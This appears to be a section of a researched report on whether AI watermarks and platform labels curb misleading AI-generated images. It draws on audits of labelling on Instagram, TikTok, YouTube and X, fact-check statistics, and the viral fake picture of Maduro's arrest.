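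Nemecek and colleagues tested a joint check of this sort on 3,500 images, and it classified every one correctly. However, they made all the images with AI, including those that the check classed as "authenticated" because they had a valid record and no watermark. The perfect score shows that software can spot a contradiction between marks, but it is little evidence that software can recognise a real photograph.

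Watermarks can also be forged. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which attackers transplanted watermarks made with open-source tools, so a genuine photograph could be falsely marked as AI-generated. A politician could then use the watermark to dismiss an embarrassing picture. Detectors can make mistakes even when nobody has forged a watermark. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The posters' denials do not prove that the detector was wrong, but the case is a good reason not to punish anyone based on a watermark alone.

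### What a breakable mark still catches

Defenders of watermarking argue that even a removable mark catches casual use, because most people who post AI pictures don't try to remove it. *Watermarks in the Sand* says that weak watermarks can make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce, although they won't stop a determined attacker. Goonatilake and Ateniese also see a use for them in screening and moderation.

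A fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread in July 2026 even though it had a SynthID watermark. The watermark survived when people took screenshots of the picture and shared them on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark and exposed the fake, but only after many people had shared the picture.

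One SynthID success cannot show how common removal is, partly because fakes whose makers removed the watermark never appear among the successes. The effect of removal also depends on how widely those fakes spread. Suppose 95% of marked fakes come from people who leave the watermark alone, and it survives ordinary handling in 98% of those cases. If all the fakes spread equally well, k, the proportion of marks that survive, weighted by how often each fake is shared, is about 0.93. If the 5% whose makers remove the watermark attract half of all shares, k falls to 0.49. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for jokes, careless reposts and amateur hoaxes, and weakest for organised campaigns with the skill to reach a large audience.

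## Fakes that never carry a mark

Many fakes never carry a watermark, either because people made them without AI or because the AI tool didn't add one.

### Where a picture came from and whether it misleads

When US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, social media filled with pictures of the event, only some of which were real. Three of the examples below come from Chopra's (2026) article for the news agency AFP, *AI and outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture*. The picture of Italy's prime minister comes from *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (EDMO, 2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory's network of fact-checkers. The table sorts these posts into the four categories that Wittenberg and colleagues described.

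| | Made with AI | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | A picture of Giorgia Meloni wearing a Palestinian flag at the UN General Assembly | A 2003 photograph of the captured Saddam Hussein, posted as a picture of Maduro |
| **Not misleading** | A joke clip of Maduro and Donald Trump dancing in the Oval Office | A news photograph of Maduro in handcuffs at a Manhattan helipad |

An AI watermark can show that an image or video was made with AI, but not whether it is deceptive. Even a perfect detector would flag the harmless AI-generated dancing clip and miss the fake Saddam Hussein photograph, which was made without AI.

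That photograph is genuine, and only the caption is false. The same is true of a video Trump shared that supposedly showed Venezuelans celebrating in the streets in their underwear. AFP's fact-checkers found that it showed students on a traditional run at the University of California, Los Angeles. Content Credentials could sometimes expose a false date, because some cameras sign a record of when they took a picture. But this works only if the photographer used such a camera and the record survived reposting.

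Ordinary editing can mislead too. In 2019, someone slowed down a real video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. Changing the speed of a video doesn't require AI, so a platform looking for AI marks would have found none.

AI images and videos of real events are harder to place in the table. In September 2026, EDMO's fact-checkers came across AI-made videos of real floods in Nepal and Tibet and of a real eruption of the Indonesian volcano Anak Krakatau. An AI-made "first photograph" of Maduro in custody was a similar case, since he really was in custody. Chiara Vercellone, an analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, told AFP that fact-checkers find such visuals harder to expose because they often come close to reality.

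### How much misleading content involves AI

The best measurement comes from SIMODS, a European project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. Its report, *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025.

The researchers searched for posts using about 100 keywords per language, on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The search found about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views. After filtering out irrelevant posts, the team drew a random sample of 500 for each platform in each country. Posts with more views were more likely to be chosen, so the sample reflects what people see and not just what they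 post. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000.

Professional fact-checkers then judged whether each post made a verifiably false or misleading claim that could harm the public. A second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of the posts, and the two agreed on the category 85% of the time. For each misleading post, the fact-checkers recorded whether it contained AI-generated images or video and whether it had a visible label.

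| Platform | Misleading posts, as a share of relevant posts | Share of misleading posts with AI images or video | Engagement of low-credibility accounts, compared with credible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 2 times |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 11 times |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 9 times |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 10 times |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 4 times |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | None found | No clear difference |

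The first column of figures compares misleading posts with credible posts and statements of opinion on the same topics. It leaves out abusive posts, and borderline ones that support a false story without stating anything false.

Even if every AI tool marked its output, every mark survived, and platforms labelled every marked post, most of the misleading posts in this sample would still have no AI label: 76% on TikTok, 81% on YouTube, 93% on Facebook, and over 95% on X and Instagram.

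The AI shares are also rough estimates of a, the AI-made share of fake content in the formula for prevented sharing. They are rough because the sample is based on views, while a is based on how often posts are shared. If a label cut sharing by a fifth, as in the invented example, perfect marking would prevent about 5% of the sharing of misleading posts on TikTok and about 0.5% on Instagram.

The true AI shares could be higher, because the fact-checkers identified AI material by eye and probably missed some. Even if they caught only half of it, the shares would be 48% on TikTok and 38% on YouTube, so most misleading posts there would still contain no AI images or video. Text posts, which the researchers did not check for AI, also lower the percentages on the other platforms, but this matters less for TikTok and YouTube because their posts are videos.

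The AI shares may also overstate what a label could achieve, because they include any post that contained AI material, even if the false claim was in the words. In one YouTube video from the sample, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat with fake diplomas behind her, claimed that honey can raise testosterone in humans. Some studies have looked for this effect in rats, but there is no solid evidence for it in people. The video had 61,700 views and no AI label. A label would have helped viewers by showing that the doctor did not exist, but it would not have shown whether the claim about honey was true. On both TikTok and YouTube, more than half of the AI-made misleading posts were about health.

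Only 16.5% of the misleading posts with AI material had a visible label, whether from the platform or the person who posted it. Science Feedback also gives label rates of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, with none on the other platforms. These figures probably show how much each platform contributed to the overall rate, since they add up to roughly 16.5%. They can't be each platform's own rate, because the overall rate can't be higher than every platform's rate.

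In the formula, the 16.5% reflects the combined effect of tools marking their output (m), marks surviving (k) and platforms turning them into labels (r). It probably overstates what marks achieved, because some labels came from people who admitted using AI. It also does not show whether the labels appeared before most people had seen the posts.

Low-credibility accounts, which repeatedly mislead people, do not seem to need much AI to attract attention. On X, they received about ten times as much engagement (likes, comments and shares per post, relative to follower count) as credible accounts, although only 4.4% of misleading posts there contained AI material. On TikTok, that percentage was far higher, but the engagement gap was much smaller. Low-credibility accounts tend to have fewer followers, but most of the gaps remained when accounts of similar size were compared. On TikTok, a gap remained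 only among the largest accounts. These figures describe whole accounts, so they cannot show whether AI fakes spread further than other fakes.

### Is the AI share rising?

The SIMODS figures are more than a year old, and they can't show a trend because the project had not measured the AI share before. EDMO has monthly figures on how many of its members' fact-checks concern AI-made or AI-altered content.

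AI cases made up a record share of fact-checks in October 2025, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025), so the SIMODS sample does not come from a month with unusually little AI disinformation. The share set another record in December, when EDMO (2026) counted 252 AI cases among 1,605 fact-checks, or 16%. RTP's *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026) reports that the share fell in April and May, then rose in June and July. In June it was 15%, four percentage points higher than in May. EDMO (2026) thought the rise was probably due to a craze for AI-generated "fan cams" during the men's football World Cup. The share dropped in August and returned to 15% in September, with 235 AI cases among 1,525 fact-checks.

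The monthly figures varied a good deal between December 2025 and September 2026 but did not rise overall. Growth is much clearer over a longer period. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa studied 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2% of the AI cases dated from January 2024 to March 2026 (Agência Brasil, 2026). *What's the harm?* (O'Leary, 2026), a summary of research by Full Fact, also describes AI fakes as a fast-growing share of what fact-checkers investigate.

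Fact-checkers choose which posts to examine, so none of these figures comes from a random sample. They might favour AI fakes because those are newsworthy, or miss some that look real. Still, EDMO's list of the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe in September 2026 also suggests that false stories don't need AI to spread widely. It mentions AI in only two of the five, and one of those also involved other misleading material.

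### How many image generators mark their output

Even when someone uses AI to make a fake, the tool may not mark it. In *Missing the Mark*, published in *Policy & Internet*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2026) examined 50 widely used image generators and found machine-readable marking in 19 of them (38%).

The researchers took most of the tools from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The others were popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. With each tool, they made at least one harmless picture, of a PhD student, and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a tool blocked images of Trump, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht.

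A tool passed if its pictures carried an invisible watermark, a digital fingerprint or metadata about their AI origin, or if its documentation said it used one of these. The researchers ran the detectors they could obtain on the pictures and looked through any available code, so they could have missed a watermark that a developer had not disclosed.

An earlier version of the paper, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, lists the result for every tool:

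| Type of generator | Tested | With any machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 10 | 8 |
| Services connecting to another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that do not disclose whose model they use | 15 | 3 |

The 38% includes some weak marking. Eleven of the 19 tools had no invisible watermark and relied mainly on easily lost metadata. The other eight had one, but five of them added it to only some of the pictures. Only nine of the 50 tools put a visible notice on the deepfake, and five of those let users remove it.

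Large companies have done more since then, and OpenAI, for example, has added SynthID. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the Californian and European laws took effect in August 2026. The share of tools that mark their output has therefore probably risen.

The share of AI pictures that carry a mark may well be higher than the share of tools that add one, because the biggest companies' tools make a great many pictures and mark them most reliably. But this helps less with deliberate fakes, because a forger could choose one of the 31 tools in which the study found no mark.

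### Why downloadable models can skip the watermark

Some developers, including Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, let people download their image models. These are called open-weight models because the download includes the weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then make pictures on it without using the developer's website.

A model's weights usually do not contain the watermark. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs have used an open-source program that adds it after the model has finished the picture. A user can delete that step, or run the same weights in other software that never included it. A watermark in the starting noise is just as easy to avoid, because the user's own software supplies the noise. Metadata is present only if the program that saves the file writes it.

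Rijsbosch and colleagues found the open-source watermark in six tools whose providers had not mentioned using it, perhaps because the software added it by default. But they could not find it in many other tools that used models from the same two companies.

Researchers have also developed ways to build the watermark into the model itself, so that every picture it generates is marked. Rijsbosch and colleagues favour this approach because businesses that use a model would then have to make an effort to remove the watermark rather than to add it. They also think Hugging Face could help enforce this for the models it hosts. That would probably lead to watermarks in images from many small apps whose developers had neglected to add them. It would be less effective against a skilled forger, who could retrain the downloaded weights to weaken the watermark. Developers also can't take back the unmarked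 models that people have already downloaded.

### Do AI fakes deserve special treatment?

A supporter of marking could accept all this and still argue that AI fakes deserve special attention because they are cheap to make, realistic and increasingly common, and each of these points has some merit.

AI makes it easy to produce fakes in bulk. The channel with the fake Dr. Navarro posted only AI-generated videos of her, had 27,800 subscribers and earned money through YouTube. Reposting an old photograph is even easier, but it requires a photograph that fits the story. AI can generate a picture for any story, or a doctor to recommend any remedy. People who make such videos for money may have little reason to remove marks if labels do not reduce their earnings, so marking could work relatively well on them.

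Realism is a weaker argument for giving AI fakes special treatment, since no AI picture can look more real than a real photograph. But old photographs are easier to trace. A reverse image search can lead a fact-checker to an earlier copy of the Saddam Hussein picture, while a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to find. For the generated picture, a watermark may be the quickest way to show that it is fake. This seems the best reason for special treatment, although it supports giving fact-checkers good detectors more than putting labels in everyone's feed.

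AI fakes are much more common than they were a few years ago and may become more common still. But the share of misleading posts that contain AI material would have to more than double from its October 2025 level on TikTok, and rise about nineteenfold on Instagram, before such posts were the majority.

AI fakes also vary greatly in how much harm they can do. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint project with the University of Westminster, examined 112 examples that people in Britain saw between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 41% had substantial potential to contribute to specific harms, such as violent unrest, financial scams or damage to health, and that the other 59% had little or none. Of all the examples, 16% were only narrowly inaccurate. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that a label based only on how a picture was made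 would treat some very different posts alike.

If labels made AI fakes less effective, some people would probably return to posting old footage with new captions. That would be easy for someone faking a flood, because there is plenty of footage of real floods, but harder for a channel built around a doctor who does not exist.

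## What platforms do with the marks they receive

A mark that survives helps someone scrolling through a feed only if the platform reads it and shows a label. Researchers can test this step by uploading AI-made files and counting the labels that appear. Platforms failed to label about two thirds of the posts in one such test in October 2025, and about two fifths in a different test in September 2026.

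### From upload to label

Suppose someone downloads the bridge picture from Gemini and uploads the original file to a platform. The file arrives with Content Credentials in its metadata and a SynthID watermark in its pixels. The platform then re-encodes the picture, saving new copies in the sizes and formats its apps need. Those copies usually lack the metadata, so the platform has to read it before re-encoding and record the result in its own database. The watermark normally survives re-encoding, so software could look for it before or after. Finally, the platform decides whether to show a label, how to word it and where to put it.

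Platforms disclose little about what they do with these marks. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the published policies of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. TikTok and YouTube said they read C2PA metadata, Instagram referred to "industry-standard AI signals", and X named no method. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube also recognise the output of their own AI tools.

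TikTok and YouTube did not list SynthID or any other invisible watermark among their methods, and Instagram's phrase may or may not cover one. YouTube also has a newer detection system, but its announcement, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, mentions only "new internal signals". Those signals may well include SynthID, since Google owns both SynthID and YouTube.

This matters because a platform that reads only metadata will miss a screenshot of the bridge picture, however well SynthID survives.

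### The first audits

In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%.

Some of the misses should have been easy to avoid. Google and Meta regularly failed to label files from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but none of the other AI videos, even though it had announced in May 2024 that it would automatically label content from other platforms (EU DisinfoLab, 2024). Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

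In the same month, reporters tested a single video for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They made it with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the Content Credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video, and viewers had to open the description to see the label, "Altered or synthetic content", which does not mention AI.

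One clip can't establish a failure rate, and Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images. But TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, and neither labelled the clip.

Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved since October. Labelling depended on the tool that made the file, the platform, and the device used to upload it.

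Incompatible formats explain some of these results. Meta AI recorded that a picture was AI-generated in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put the same information in a signed Content Credentials record. IPTC concluded from Indicator's results that Instagram seemed to check the ordinary field but not Content Credentials, and that LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked both, but it could read only OpenAI's simpler version of Content Credentials and missed Google's.

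So at that time, Pinterest would probably have missed the bridge picture from Gemini, even with its record intact, but labelled a similar one from ChatGPT. IPTC recommends that every AI tool write the information in both places, which would be an easy improvement because platforms wouldn't have to agree on a single format.

### Seventeen files on four platforms

Rijsbosch and colleagues used a wider range of tools. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image or video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool could make both, so they got nine images and eight videos. They checked each file for marks, then posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had put an automatic AI label on 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

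| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March 2026 audit | Labelled in the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | No data |
| Pinterest | 67% | No data |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | No data | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The September test was small, used one new account on each platform, and had a different mix of tools from Indicator's. Still, Instagram appears to have improved, as it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies whose tools Indicator had used. Progress elsewhere was less steady. YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video in the test.

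Grouping the same 59 uploads by AI tool shows how uneven the results were:

| AI tool | Machine-readable marks found | Uploads with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Content Credentials and SynthID | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | Content Credentials | 6 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata | 3 of 4 |
| CapCut | Content Credentials | 5 of 7 |
| Meta AI | Other metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | Content Credentials and SynthID | 2 of 3 |
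| Adobe | Content Credentials | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials, plus SynthID on the image | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | None | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | Other metadata | 1 of 7 |

Only Gemini's files received a label on every platform. X did not label either file from CapCut, which belongs to the same company as TikTok, and YouTube did not label the video from Grok, the AI tool connected with X. TikTok did not label OpenAI's image, even though the file carried Content Credentials, which TikTok says it reads.

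Luma's two files had a visible watermark, but the researchers found no machine-readable mark in them. Instagram still labelled the image and YouTube labelled the video, so both platforms probably use some method besides reading standard marks. Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

That 65% is a rough guide to r, the factor in the formula for prevented sharing that covers reading marks and showing labels in time. It is probably too high for ordinary fakes, because the test files came straight from the tools with their metadata intact, while many fakes reach a platform as screenshots or as copies from another app. The test also didn't measure whether the labels appeared early enough, since the researchers looked for them only after a day.

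The platforms labelled 11 of the 13 uploads that carried SynthID, and both misses were on TikTok. But all of those files also had Content Credentials, so this test doesn't show whether any platform read the watermark. Uploading screenshots of the same pictures would be a simple way to find out.

### What remains after the upload

Before deleting the posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded copies wherever the platform allowed it and checked them again. Most of the original marks had gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools still recognised the files they had recognised before. This helps fact-checkers, who often have only a copy from social media. It is less helpful if someone downloads the bridge picture from one platform and posts it on another that reads only metadata.

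A platform could prevent this by writing a new record into the copy it serves. TikTok seems to do so consistently. When it has labelled a post, the downloaded file carries both ordinary metadata and Content Credentials that record the label. Some YouTube downloads had Content Credentials, while the other two platforms mostly added nothing. TikTok already writes these records at scale, so technical difficulty is not a convincing reason for the others to leave them out.

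### Labels on the deepfakes in people's feeds

People who post real deepfakes may have avoided marks, so test uploads can't show how many of those deepfakes get a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts from the four platforms at the end of August 2026. They used new accounts to search for 20 keywords. Fifteen related to risks for society, such as "war", "storm" and "migrants", and five to AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai".

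Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, with 100 from the risk keywords and 25 from the AI keywords on each platform. At least two of them judged each post. They counted it as a deepfake if it showed clear signs of generation or manipulation and a viewer with little digital experience, watching once at normal speed, could take it for a real recording. They did not consider existing labels or whether the creator meant to deceive anyone.

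The 400 posts from the risk keywords included 43 deepfakes, of which 14, or 33%, had an AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate for this kind of search could plausibly be from about 20% to 47%. Rates for individual platforms ranged from 20% to 50%, but each platform contributed only about 11 of these deepfakes on average, too few to rank the platforms reliably.

The platforms may not have found all 14 by reading marks. On Instagram and TikTok, where the data distinguish creators' labels from the platforms' own, creators had added about 40% of the labels in the full collection. Therefore, probably fewer than 33% of fakes receive a label because of a mark.

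Labels were much more common on AI posts that the researchers found through the AI keywords. One likely reason is that people who write "madewithai" in a caption aren't trying to fool anybody, so they are more willing to declare the use of AI and less likely to remove marks. If so, labels are most common on posts whose viewers have the least need for them, because the captions already disclose the use of AI.

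The sample almost certainly missed some convincing deepfakes, because the researchers required clear signs of AI generation. Five posts turned out to have a platform label even though the researchers had spent a long time on them and found no such signs. This favours marks, because a detector that reads them doesn't depend on visible flaws, which are disappearing as generators improve.

The 59 deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. But they include labelled posts and posts found with the AI keywords, and the researchers gathered them through the platforms' recommendation systems, which favour popular posts. The view counts therefore don't show that unlabelled deepfakes spread further than labelled ones.

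Labelling has improved since 2025, though the studies use different samples. The 33% labelling rate is twice the 16.5% that the SIMODS researchers found for misleading posts with AI material in October 2025. In June 2025, the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI posts in its TikTok searches and under a quarter of those on Instagram, even counting AI hashtags as labels. Creators had added most of those labels, but platforms now add a larger share.

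On YouTube, labels were especially common on posts uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, shortly after YouTube introduced its new detection system. Better detection may be the cause, but a rise in AI uploads would also make labels more common.

### Where the label appears

TikTok and X show all their AI labels on the post itself. Instagram and YouTube put some only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. In the full collection, viewers could see 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's without clicking. An audit that counts every label overstates how many people see the labels.

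YouTube made its labels more prominent in May 2026. On realistic AI content, the label now appears directly below the player for long videos and on top of the picture for Shorts, its short vertical videos. For cartoons, obviously unreal scenes and slight alterations, the label stays in the expanded description. This division is sensible because it reserves the visible label for videos that could fool someone, such as a realistic video of the collapsed bridge.

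Few people click on a label to learn more. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), Instagram displayed its "AI info" label more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024, and users clicked on it or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly once for every 17,000 displays. On Facebook the rate was about once for every 15,000. These figures don't show that people ignored the label, since they can read it without clicking, but they suggest that hardly anyone sees an explanation that requires a click.

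Platforms also word their labels differently. X uses "Made with AI", TikTok uses "Contains AI-generated media", and YouTube's visible label is just "AI". These labels all describe how the content was made, and Meta's "AI info" doesn't even make clear whether AI produced the whole picture or only retouched it.

Meta also has a stronger "High Risk AI" label but has used it sparingly. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, an account run by someone in the Philippines and posing as a news outlet posted an AI-generated video of damaged buildings that it claimed were in the Israeli city of Haifa. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*, the video had more than 700,000 views, and Meta declined to remove it or add the stronger label even after a user reported it.

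The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the decision not to label the video. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Board asked Meta to apply its high-risk labels "much more frequently" and to improve how automated systems refer posts for them. A mark could help those systems identify posts to refer, but someone would still have to judge how much harm the video could do.

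### Real photographs with AI labels

Platforms also put AI labels on real photographs, which has made labelling harder to expand. Photographers complained soon after Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label in May 2024. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that Instagram labelled because the photographer had retouched a speck of dust in Photoshop.

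PetaPixel also found that Instagram no longer flagged an edited picture after staff copied it onto a blank Photoshop document and saved it again. A forger could therefore avoid the label in about a minute, even though the same system could embarrass an honest photographer by flagging their work.

In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta confirms that minor AI edits were triggering the label and surprising creators. Meta therefore changed the wording to "AI info" to cover content either made or edited with AI. The new label was accurate for more pictures, but it no longer helped viewers tell a cleaned-up photograph from an invented scene.

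The problem returned in 2026. *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, says that users had seen an "AI Content" label on photographs after removing the background with the design tool Canva, while some AI-generated pictures had no label. The cause was unclear, and user complaints can't show how common the errors are.

In the Galata Tower case, the platform apparently read the mark correctly, because the photographer had used an AI tool. This differs from a watermark detector's false positive, and a more accurate detector would not prevent it. The platform would need to consider what the tool did to the picture. Content Credentials can record this, so a platform could show the visible label only when the record indicates that AI generated the scene or changed something important in it.

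YouTube deals with mistakes by letting creators overrule many automatic labels. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, a creator who disagrees with a label can usually remove it by answering "No" to a question about AI use. Creators can't remove the label this way if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools, contains C2PA metadata, or was labeled after a manual review.

These exceptions make marks more useful than the audits suggest. Suppose two people post fake videos of a tornado approaching a real city, the first with C2PA metadata and the second without any mark. YouTube's software might recognise both as AI-made, but only the second person could switch the label off. YouTube may penalise creators who consistently fail to disclose their use of AI, including by removing their videos, but this may not deter someone who needs to deceive people only once.

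YouTube announced in May that the AI label would be permanent when C2PA metadata showed that a video was "fully generative AI", but its help page applies the rule to any content with C2PA metadata. If YouTube follows the broader version, someone who used AI to tidy up a corner of real footage may be unable to contest the label.

### Why platforms do not label more

Critics often suspect that platforms label AI-generated content weakly because stronger labelling would cost them money. Some of the facts behind this suspicion are well documented, but the motive is an inference.

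Platforms have a conflict of interest over AI content. Meta invests heavily in AI and has built its chatbot into Instagram and Facebook (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Google, TikTok and X also have AI tools. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, observes that platforms encourage people to use AI while trying to limit AI content. They can also make money from that content. YouTube, for example, states that a label alone does not affect whether a video can earn money or how YouTube recommends it.

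Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that AI labels may reduce engagement with a post, and note that this might discourage creators from disclosing AI use. Platforms would also have a motive to hold back labels, since they sell advertising around that engagement. But none of the audits includes internal documents or other direct evidence that a platform did so for this reason.

Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helps to lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases, the mark has survived and the platform has read it but chosen not to show users a label.

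Outside experts mostly blame a lack of effort. Hany Farid told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms", and Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, said platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow if they had "the will to prioritize it". Both know the technology well but have a stake in it, because Farid co-founded a company that detects deepfakes and IPTC maintains one of the metadata standards.

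Low priority seems to explain platforms' failure to label AI content better than deliberate concealment does. A platform hiding AI content to protect its own tools would presumably start with what those tools produce, but in October 2025 TikTok labelled only its own tools' output. Meta did miss much of its own output, but TechSpot reports that the Oversight Board was concerned that Meta also attached Content Credentials to it inconsistently, which looks more like poor coordination. Instagram improved rapidly between March and September 2026, which suggests that much of the work was feasible all along.

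Platforms may also be cautious about labelling because they fear making errors. Users often complain when a platform wrongly labels their photographs, but rarely when it misses a deepfake they posted. After its trouble with labelling in 2024, Meta had reason to be careful regardless of its commercial interests.

Platforms have recently become stricter. At the end of August 2026, Instagram announced that it would demote AI-generated profiles that did not label themselves, but not other AI content (Bell, 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*). In November, X began testing a new automated way to detect and tag AI posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

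On 2 December, Meta said that creators on Instagram and Facebook must label all realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. Instagram's previous rule had not covered images. If Meta detects an unlabelled item, it will limit the item's reach until the creator declares the use of AI or wins a review. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

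The new rule gives creators a reason to be honest, but Meta can enforce it only against AI content it detects. Someone who posts the bridge picture with its marks intact now risks losing most of the audience, but removing the marks first, or using a tool that never adds them, makes that risk much smaller unless Meta's other detection methods are good. No audit has yet tested those methods under the new rule.

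## How fast a picture spreads and when its mark is read

A label can affect only people who see a post after the label appears. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked for labels 24 hours after uploading their test files. Most posts have reached most of their audience by then. One fake photograph from January 2026 carried a working watermark from the moment it went online and still drew millions of views.

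### The Maduro arrest picture

On 3 January 2026, Donald Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. The public had no photographs of the arrest yet. A man in Spain who posts on X as Ian Weber asked Nano Banana Pro, an image generator in Google's Gemini, for a grainy photo of Maduro "detained by American assault forces". He cropped off Gemini's visible logo and posted the picture within 20 minutes of Trump's announcement. Weber had fewer than 78 followers. He told AFP, in an interview published by Malay Mail, that he wanted to see whether such a small account could make a picture go viral.

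The picture showed Maduro on an airfield, flanked by men in military fatigues. Tuquero (2026) reports in *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* that Benny Johnson, a conservative activist, posted it on Facebook the same day and that users shared his post 14,000 times. In *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien reported for Euronews that the Portuguese party Chega, a Polish member of the European Parliament and several online media outlets also shared it. One Spanish post on X had 2.6 million views.

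Some users tried to check the picture by asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, which sometimes answered that the picture was authentic. Gemini already offered a better check. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that anyone could upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made it. But users had to leave X and know which company's tool to try.

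Members of the EBU's verification network found SynthID watermarks in pictures of the arrest hours before the White House released a real photograph of Maduro in custody, according to EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* (2026). AFP and other news agencies also reported that Weber's picture contained the watermark.

The picture kept spreading regardless. On Monday, Weber commented under his original post that he had made the picture with AI, but almost nobody engaged with the comment. He left the post online because he feared fact-checkers would otherwise lose track of the picture's origin. On 14 January, AAP FactCheck was still debunking it in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* (2026), again using SynthID.

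Other misleading images and videos of the operation also spread alongside Weber's picture. NewsGuard counted seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos, which together drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days, The Standard reported.

The fake picture misled people about what Maduro's arrest looked like, but the arrest did happen. Full Fact pointed out that genuine images of his arrival in the United States show him at night among people in black jackets. An "AI-generated" label would have been accurate, while a label saying only "False" might have led some viewers to doubt the arrest itself.

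### What the watermark gave fact-checkers

The watermark gave fact-checkers firm evidence in the first few hours, when they had no older original to find and no official photograph for comparison. Full Fact later added other evidence, including odd reflections and textures that a forensics expert noticed.

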